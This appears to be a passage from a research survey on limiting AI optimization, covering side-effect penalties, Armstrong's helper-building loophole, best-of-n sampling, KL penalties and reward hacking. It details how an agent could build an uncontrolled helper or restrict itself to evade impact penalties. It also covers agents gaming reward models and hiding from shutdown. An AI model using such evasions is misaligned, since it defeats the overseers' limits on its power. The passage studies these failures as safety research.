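A charge for side effects has to measure them somehow, and designers can't list everything an agent might break. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, proposed measuring how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. In an interview with Filan (2021), Turner described starting from a partial goal, such as "Make me widgets", that leaves out any mention of breaking things. The agent then maximizes

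R(s,a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s,∅)

R(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The designers supply some auxiliary goals. Qᵢ is the total reward the agent could earn on goal i if it took the action and then pursued only that goal, with later rewards counting for less.

Suppose that doing nothing leaves the agent with abilities of 10, 8 and 2 on three auxiliary goals, and an action would make them 10, 5 and 4. The changes add up to 5 and the abilities under inaction add up to 20, so the penalty is λ × 0.25. Breaking a vase lowers the agent's ability on every goal that involves the vase. Gaining power raises its ability on most goals, and the penalty covers gains too. If it covered only losses, the agent could hide from people about to switch it off without being penalized, because hiding only preserves abilities it would have lost.

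The agent compares each action with doing nothing on that turn. Comparing it instead with a world in which the agent had never acted can lead the agent to undo its own work. After earning a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, a robot would put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the robot.

Turner and colleagues tested the design in five small grid worlds with randomly generated auxiliary goals. The agent achieved the best outcome in all five, while an ordinary learner did so in two. As few as five random goals were enough to prevent side effects. The agent could only move or wait in these worlds, so it had no chance to build a helper. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extended the tests to larger worlds based on the Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules create complex patterns.

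### Armstrong's counterexample

Armstrong's *Appendix* (2020) describes a world with that chance. A robot earns a reward when any robot reaches a blue button at the far end of a very long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, and a robot that touches one can jump anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful. The only auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button that only a teleporting robot can reach, so the robot's ability to achieve it depends on its distance from the nearest teleporter. If the penalty is heavy enough, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from a teleporter and never touching one.

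Now suppose there are parts for a second robot nearby.

1. The first robot writes a program for the helper. If the first robot ever tries to reach the red button, the helper will help or hinder it just enough to leave its prospects as they were. Otherwise the helper will go to the blue button by the fastest route.
2. The robot assembles the helper without moving any closer to a teleporter or farther from one. Its own quickest way to the red button stays the same, so it pays no penalty.
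3. It switches the helper on. The penalty depends on how well the first robot would do if it now pursued the red button, and in that case the helper would cancel out its own effect. The penalty is still zero.
4. The first robot does nothing from then on. There is no difference between doing nothing and doing nothing, so it never pays a penalty again. The helper walks into a teleporter and jumps to the blue button.

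Building the helper is worthwhile whenever it takes at least three fewer turns than walking to the blue button. Writing the program first matters because a half-built helper that the robot could still reprogram might count as an increase in the robot's abilities.

Armstrong also proved more generally that creating a helper leaves every Qᵢ unchanged if the helper would dismantle itself as soon as the original agent pursued an auxiliary goal, whatever the helper does the rest of the time. The proof assumes that the agent can create the helper in a single action. Armstrong granted that the argument was weakest on whether a real agent could complete every stage of construction without a penalty, but expected that a superintelligent agent usually could.

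### Which penalties a helper defeats

Armstrong's longer post, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, compares several versions of the penalty. In one, the designers compare the present with a world in which the agent had never acted, so the agent can't cancel the penalty just by stopping. The agent starts eight moves from the red button and incurs a penalty whenever it is closer than that. The direct route to the blue button takes 9 turns but passes near the red one, and a detour that avoids the penalty takes 28. A helper can take the direct route without triggering the penalty, because the agent itself is still eight moves from the red button. Building the helper is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 19 turns.

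The penalty still constrains the helper in this version. If the helper stepped onto the red button, the agent would achieve the auxiliary goal just by waiting, which would count as an increase in the agent's ability. But the penalty has become weaker, because the helper only has to avoid pressing the button, while the agent must not gain the power to press it.

The helper also has to be outside the agent's control. If it obeyed commands from the agent, such as "go south", its power would count as the agent's own. A penalty meant to keep an agent weak can therefore reward it for creating a strong helper that it can't command, which is probably worse than the agent keeping the power for itself.

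Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe two other penalties that Armstrong considered. For "twenty billion questions", designers choose a vast number of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the mean brightness at the poles, and charge the agent for shifting them. "Relative reachability" charges it for making states of the world harder to reach. Armstrong's conclusions were:

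| Penalty | What it charges for | Does a helper defeat it if the comparison is with doing nothing this turn? | And with never having acted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Changes to chosen facts | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Lost abilities | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility preservation | Lost and gained abilities | Yes | Mostly |

Using a helper does not let an agent avoid a penalty for lost abilities when the penalty compares its abilities with those it would have had if it had never acted. An agent that gave its only pair of legs to an independent helper could no longer reach the red button itself, and would be penalized for that. It could still use a helper that obeyed its orders.

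Armstrong states more generally that an agent can evade this kind of penalty by restricting its own future actions, so the loophole doesn't require a second agent. If the robot made itself unable to turn while walking, it could go straight past the red button without ever being able to step onto it, and would incur no penalty. An agent that can edit its own code has many ways to restrict itself in this way.

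### Turner's repair

Turner welcomed the counterexample and called the problem it raised the main open challenge in measuring impact. In February 2020 Turner proposed a new version of the penalty that drops the auxiliary goals and penalizes the agent for becoming better able to pursue its own goal. A helper can limit the agent's ability to reach a red button and still earn the agent its reward, but limiting the agent's ability to earn that reward would remove the benefit of having the helper.

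Armstrong replied with a timing trick that a commenter called Ofer had found first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the helper takes five turns to build and then ten to earn the reward. The agent programs the helper to wait one turn if it is ready on turn 5 and to start immediately if it is ready on turn 6. The reward arrives on turn 16 either way, so working or pausing on a given turn does not change the agent's prospects, and the agent incurs no penalty while it builds. Once the helper exists, the agent does nothing and still incurs no penalty.

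Turner basically agreed with Armstrong's diagnosis and wondered whether some other design would give the agent no incentive to restrict itself. Turner also noted that earlier objections had turned out to stem from design choices that could be fixed. No change had fixed this one, which was evidence, though not very strong evidence, that it was a harder problem.

### Counting a helper's work as the agent's own

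*Mild optimization* sets a requirement that would rule out all these tricks, including handing the hard optimizing to a fast car painter or a teleporting robot. If an agent creates another optimizer, its optimizing power should count toward the agent's own total, and a plan that pushes the total too high should fail. The same applies to daemons, Arbital's term for optimizers that emerge as a by-product of the agent's work.

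Armstrong considered adding the helper's abilities to the penalty and found that designers would first have to define what a helper is and what it could do. The helper in the corridor might have no choices at all. It could even be a boulder that the agent sets rolling toward the blue button. It makes little sense to calculate what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south, and much the same is true of a helper with a fixed program, because the program determines its path just as physics determines the boulder's.

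Thermostats, which optimize only very weakly, raise the same difficulty. If the designers exempt such simple devices, an agent could combine a million of them into something powerful. If they count every device in full, the agent can hardly do ordinary work.

A commenter on Armstrong's longer post said the loophole exists because the penalty treats helpers and humans alike. The agent shouldn't be penalized for what people do independently, or it would have a reason to hold them back, but that exemption also covers what an independent helper does. The commenter gave the example of a child who breaks a vase. Whether the parents are responsible depends on the child's age and much else, and the commenter expected a robust penalty to need similarly detailed rules. Turner disagreed, calling responsibility a "red herring" and arguing that simple measures already worked in complex environments.

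A sliding scale would avoid a sharp line between tools and agents, but it needs a unit of optimization. In 2016, Taylor and colleagues mentioned two measures of something similar but knew of no attempt to use either to limit excessive optimization.

- **Universal intelligence**, from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, is an agent's average performance across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Nobody can calculate it exactly. It also measures what an agent is capable of, so a brilliant agent gets the same score whether it is painting one car or a galaxy of them.
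- **Empowerment** is the amount of information an agent's actions can convey to its future observations, which is a way of measuring control. Turner and colleagues objected that it depends too much on how the designers encode the actions. It also ignores what is at stake. A machine that can display any of 1,024 messages has ten bits of empowerment, while one that can either launch a missile or not has one bit. A helper that the agent can't control adds nothing to the agent's score, so Armstrong's loophole remains.

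Measuring physical change fails for a different reason. Naiff and Goel relay an argument that an AI's work might slightly unbalance the Earth and so shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. Killing everyone would displace far less mass, so it would count as a trivial effect. The density ratio used for quantilizers does cover helper agents, but only if designers have a base distribution they trust.

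### Removing the reason to build a helper

If nobody can count a helper's work, an alternative is to remove the agent's incentive to use one. Taylor and colleagues suggested in 2016 that research on this could greatly simplify mild optimization. If a system had no incentive to modify itself or outsource computation, its designers could adjust its capabilities until its results were just good enough, without worrying that it would acquire more resources and start maximizing. Taylor and colleagues hoped for a general method that would remove many such incentives at once, since existing work dealt only with particular ones, such as the incentive to avoid being switched off, and had major shortcomings.

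Later work has remained piecemeal. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) proves that one agent design stays corrigible (people can still correct it) in a broad range of model worlds. The basic version of the agent has an incentive to preserve its reward function but might rewrite it as an equivalent one. To simplify the proof, the paper requires the agent to leave the function unchanged whenever one of its best actions allows this. A similar rule could stop an agent from building a helper when an equally good plan doesn't need one. The rule would have no effect when the helper does better, as the fast car painter does.

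Side-effect penalties have kept much the same form. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes them as penalties for departing from a baseline, often one in which the agent takes no action. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt Turner's penalty to language-model agents. Their version measures changes in scores from weaker overseers instead of changes in the agent's abilities, so it penalizes the agent for creating a helper only if doing so changes those scores.

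The approach closest to MIRI's suggestion may be myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, which David Lindner of Google DeepMind discussed with Filan (2025). It is meant to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps. Developers train the AI to choose each action according to whether a person thinks it is a good one, and the AI gets no extra reward for what the action leads to later. This removes the usual reason to build a helper, which is that it would bring more reward later. But the AI would still build one if the person judging its actions thought that was sensible.

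## Language models selected by best-of-n sampling and trained in generations

Most of the designs so far exist only on paper or in small simulations, but best-of-n sampling is widely used with language models and works much like a quantilizer. The system draws n outputs from a base model, scores them with a reward model, and keeps the one with the highest score. Developers usually train the reward model on people's comparisons between pairs of answers, so it is a proxy with errors. As n grows, the system is more likely to pick an output that the reward model scores too highly.

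### Best-of-n as an approximate quantilizer

Best-of-n sampling can select an output only if it appears among the n draws. The chance of that is at most n times the output's chance of appearing in a single draw, so best-of-n sampling never makes an output more than n times as likely as the base model does. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same limit, and both limits hold however inaccurate the scores are.

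*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the exact density ratio as n × F^(n−1), where F is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than the output in question. For n = 16, the two methods compare as follows:

| Output's place in the base model's ranking | Density ratio, best-of-16 | Density ratio, quantilizer with q = 1/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.0005 | 0 |
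| 90th percentile | 3.3 | 0 |
| 95th percentile | 7.4 | 16 |
| Very top | 16 | 16 |

Best-of-16 sampling has no sharp cutoff, and about 36 percent of its picks come from below the top sixteenth of the base model's outputs, as ranked by the reward model. Its pick scores higher than a fresh draw from the base model 94 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for a quantilizer that samples only from the top sixteenth. Taylor's optimality theorem predicts that the quantilizer will score higher.

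Suppose the outputs that create a maximizer rank highest and have total probability p under the base distribution. Best-of-n sampling then selects one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is at most np. For p = 0.001, this probability is 1.6 percent when n = 16 and 63 percent when n = 1,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 would always select one.

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) derived the quantilizer's rule from a different starting point. They proved that the policy with the highest expected proxy reward, after a penalty on any density ratio above a limit M, samples from the top 1/M of the base model's outputs. A system can approximate this policy by drawing N outputs and picking one at random from the best N/M. For example, a system that draws 1,600 outputs and picks randomly from the best 100 has a limit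 of 16. If it kept only the best output, its limit would be 1,600. By picking at random from a fixed top fraction, developers can use more computation without raising the limit.

### What a KL penalty leaves open

Developers also use reward models in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a language model to score highly and subtract a KL penalty for departing from the base model. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio, weighted by how often the trained model produces each output:

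Σ Q(a) ln(Q(a)/γ(a))

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Because it is an average, it can be small even when the density ratio is enormous for an output that the model seldom produces. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a formula by which best-of-16 has a KL divergence of at most ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84 nats. Another policy with the same divergence could take an output that the model produces one time in a million and produce it about one time in six, whereas best-of-16 would produce it at most 16 times in a million.

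*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows when this weakness is fatal. It treats the proxy reward as true utility plus an error, and the result depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as the error gets larger. In a heavy-tailed distribution, that probability falls more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose the base model makes an error above t with probability 1/t², so an error above one million has a probability of one in a trillion. A policy that raises this probability to one in 10,000 and otherwise copies the base model gains at least 100 points of proxy reward on average, but its KL divergence from the base model is below 0.002 nats. With larger and rarer errors, a policy can gain any amount of proxy reward while barely diverging from the base model and being no more useful. A 0.1-quantilizer could raise the probability of an error above one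 million to at most one in 100 billion.

Kwa and colleagues also considered an agent that picks at random among outputs whose proxy reward passes a threshold, much as a quantilizer does. If the errors are heavy-tailed enough and independent of true utility, an agent with a very high threshold is no more useful than its base model, because almost every output that passes does so because of one huge error. The 1/q bound still limits the harm. If the errors are light-tailed and independent, and true utility has no upper bound, both selection and KL-penalized training can raise true utility without limit.

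To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences from Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked light-tailed, except that the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring text found a sequence so improbable under Llama that producing it 1 percent of the time would make a model diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

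This is mildly reassuring about those two reward models, but Kwa and colleagues thought that errors and true utility were probably not independent in practice. Earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues had also found that too much optimization against a reward model lowers true performance. A bounded reward would rule out the catastrophic case, but it can introduce other errors. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

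### Why a learned imitator is a poor base

A limit on how far an agent can diverge from a model that imitates people is only as good as the model's estimates of rare actions. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, explained why those estimates are hard to get right. Suppose people never press a certain button, but an imitator trained on limited data assigns pressing it a probability of one in 1,000. An agent that matches the imitator exactly, and so presses the button one time in 1,000, has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the people.

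Such errors are hardest to avoid in new situations. Cohen and colleagues studied an idealized imitator that combines every computable model of human behavior, giving shorter programs more weight. Each model has a variant that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then predicts reward-maximizing behavior. Because past data cannot distinguish the two, a variant whose program is 20 bits longer keeps at least 2⁻²⁰, or about one-millionth, of the original's weight. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then maximize reward for the rest of its life, with a total KL divergence from the imitator of no more than 20 bits, or about 14 nats. More training data helps very little, because the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows extremely slowly.

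The same reasoning sets a lower bound on p for quantilizers. In this example, maximizing after the event has a base probability of at least about one in a million, however careful the people were. Best-of-16 could raise that to only about 16 in a million, but a system that needs a q of one in a million to be useful could be certain to maximize after the event.

In the experiment, an open language model called Mixtral played a student and an agent played the teacher. The agent earned reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment, as scored by another model. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats, measured against Mixtral, over a 256-token conversation.

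With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Starting the silence used much of the budget, but once both sides were silent, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none. The 10-nat agent did the same with less success. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a density ratio of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations had a teacher who kept saying nothing to a student who had written "I didn't want to bother you". Best-of-16 sampling over whole conversations could make such silence at most 16 times as common as it is under Mixtral.

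GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as a judge, preferred the base model's conversations to the 10-nat agent's 85 percent of the time and to the 20-nat agent's 89 percent. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was about as frequent as in shorter ones with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, so a low divergence per token is little protection. The experiment supports the idea that an agent can steer an imitator into simple, inhuman behavior, but it did not test the further claim that reward-maximizing policies are themselves simple.

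As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues proposed a pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model assigns to it, and the remaining probability is the chance that it asks a person for help. With high probability, it is never more likely to take an action than the people it imitates are. A KL limit relative to this imitator is then also a limit relative to the people, as a quantilizer's 1/q limit would be. The ideal version cannot be computed, and Cohen and colleagues did not know how to approximate it efficiently.

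### Newer guarantees and alternatives to KL

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* addresses the weakness of KL penalties with a chi-squared penalty, which penalizes high density ratios more heavily. If the largest possible reward is ten times the weight on the penalty, the chi-squared penalty limits every density ratio to roughly 10, while a KL penalty of the same weight allows ratios of up to about 22,000.

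The paper also tested very large values of n. With Phi-3-Mini as the base model and the smallest of four reward models, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy on school math problems by 5.6 percent, while the chi-squared method raised it by 0.9 percent. With the largest reward model, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 13.1 percent and the chi-squared method raised it by 12.4 percent. The chi-squared penalty was therefore most useful when the reward model was poor.

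Sriraman and Block defend ordinary best-of-n. They prove that, with a well-chosen n, it is close to optimal in win rate, which is how often a method's output is better than the base model's by the true standard. But win rate ignores how much better or worse an output is, so an output that starts a disaster counts as one loss, just as a clumsy sentence does. Their result helps explain why best-of-n works well for chatbots, but it helps little in judging the risk of a rare, very harmful successor.

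*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyzes a variant of best-of-n that picks one of the n draws at random, with higher-scoring draws more likely to be picked. This gives developers finer control over the trade-off between reward and divergence. The limit of n still applies, because it holds for any rule that keeps one of n independent draws. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a "hacking threshold", the point past which stronger selection starts to lower true reward.

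*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the scores of responses that are atypical of the base model. This works if the penalty is small for typical responses and large for those that exploit the reward model. The method therefore depends on recognizing unusual outputs, which a plain limit on the density ratio does not require.

### Models that drift past a target

A language model can also lose its restraint partway through a task, without retraining or a new agent. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini on simple text versions of homeostatic tasks. At each of 100 steps, the model chose how much to consume, and random changes moved the level up or down. The model then saw its rewards and the full history of the run. Each model ran every task ten times.

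With one target, both models mostly kept the level close to it. With two independent targets, they often kept both levels close for a while and then pushed one far too high. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to their targets of 100 for about 40 steps, then let one rise to 227 above its target. In another, it kept raising its consumption by five units at a time, eventually to 325, and finished 10,978 above the target.

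In another task, the models had to divide up to ten units per step between two goals with diminishing returns. Claude 3.5 Haiku ended one run with totals of 1,076 and 154. Telling the models that balance was beneficial improved the results, but GPT-4o mini still ended one run with totals of 125 and 1,105.

The models were not maximizing their reward, although they looked like runaway maximizers. The penalty was ten points for each unit above the target, so near the end of its worst run GPT-4o mini was losing about 110,000 points in a step that earned it 325 for consumption. The models were instructed to "optimise for the best rewards", which they would have earned by staying on target. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, including that the models copied the pattern of their own recent actions or fell back on a tendency to maximize.

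They give examples of failures but no overall failure rates, and both models are much less capable than those of late 2026. The results still qualify Young's observation that models finish a task and stop. Holding a level steady has no natural end, so a model that reliably stops after painting a car may still be unreliable at keeping a room at 20 degrees.

### Five generations of best-of-16

If the models in *BioBlue* were copying themselves, each action shifted the pattern that the next one followed. Developers can cause a similar shift on a larger scale by training each model on the best outputs of the previous one. Drawing many outputs for every answer takes a lot of compute, so they may instead train a new model to produce the selected kind of output directly, which is called distillation. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) developed a distillation method and tested it on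 text summarization and on Google's Gemma models. Their repeated version uses a "moving anchor", so the reference model changes during training.

Suppose that each model perfectly imitates the best-of-16 outputs of the one before, and that the reward model stays the same. The selection compounds as it does in a line of quantilizers, so after five rounds the model is equivalent to best-of-16⁵, or best-of-1,048,576. The table shows what happens to an output that ranks highest and has a one-in-a-million chance under the original model:

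| Rounds | Equivalent n | Chance of the output | KL divergence from the original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.0016% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 256 | 0.026% | 4.5 |
| 3 | 4,096 | 0.41% | 7.3 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 6.3% | 10.1 |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 65% | 12.9 |

Relative to its predecessor, each model still has a density ratio of at most 16 and a divergence of about 1.8 nats.

*Faster WIND* (2024) analyzes the long-run result of repeated best-of-n sampling. Under the assumptions of the table, the process approaches a model that always gives the highest-scoring output the original could have produced. That model maximizes the reward model's score, even though every round applied the same modest limit on optimization.

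In practice, according to *ALMA* (2024), performance tends to level off after a few rounds, and earlier methods typically improved for about three. *ALMA* kept improving for ten rounds by training on the selected data from all rounds so far and starting each round from the original base model, which avoided some overfitting and forgetting.

Restarting from the base model does not restore the original limit, because the data from later rounds still carry the shift. Mixing in older data slows the shift. If every round contributes equally and draws its outputs from the latest model, the largest possible density ratio after five rounds is 15,504 instead of about a million. Imperfect imitation can break the limit altogether, since a student may produce outputs that its teacher never would. The shift can continue after performance plateaus, because a model can keep learning to exploit the reward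 model without giving better answers.

### What passes through training data

These calculations cover how often a model produces particular outputs, but a student may also acquire traits that its training data never display. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, which *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reexamines. They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and trained a student on those numbers, which made no reference to cats. The student sometimes became obsessed with cats too, giving answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

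Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Schrodi and colleagues found it in a small Gemma model. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. It focuses on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, which makes it harder to tell whether LoRA also explains the GPT results.

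If hidden transmission is common, developers can't confirm that a student will be mild just by reading its training data. But the trait in these experiments was a fondness for cats, so they don't show whether a student would inherit a habit of stopping at a target, or the lack of one.

Inheritance through data also differs from an agent's choice to keep its own rule. The researchers, not the cat-loving teacher, chose the data and training method that passed the trait to the student. Reflective stability concerns what an agent does when it makes those choices itself.

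With best-of-n sampling, the limit on optimization is outside the language model, in a separate program that draws the outputs and compares their scores. A model asked to set up a helper could write a program that calls the same base model with n = 1,000, or trains a copy with no KL penalty. If the base model would write such a program one time in 100 and the reward model ranks it highest, a best-of-16 system would write it about 15 percent of the time.

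A teacher could pass its restraint on to every student through the data and still choose an unrestrained helper, so inheritance and choice need separate experiments. To test inheritance, researchers could train a student on unrelated data generated by a teacher that is good at the *BioBlue* tasks, then check whether the student holds its targets better than before. To test choice, they could ask the teacher to write instructions or pick training data for a helper, in a setting where a less restrained helper would score higher on the assigned goal.
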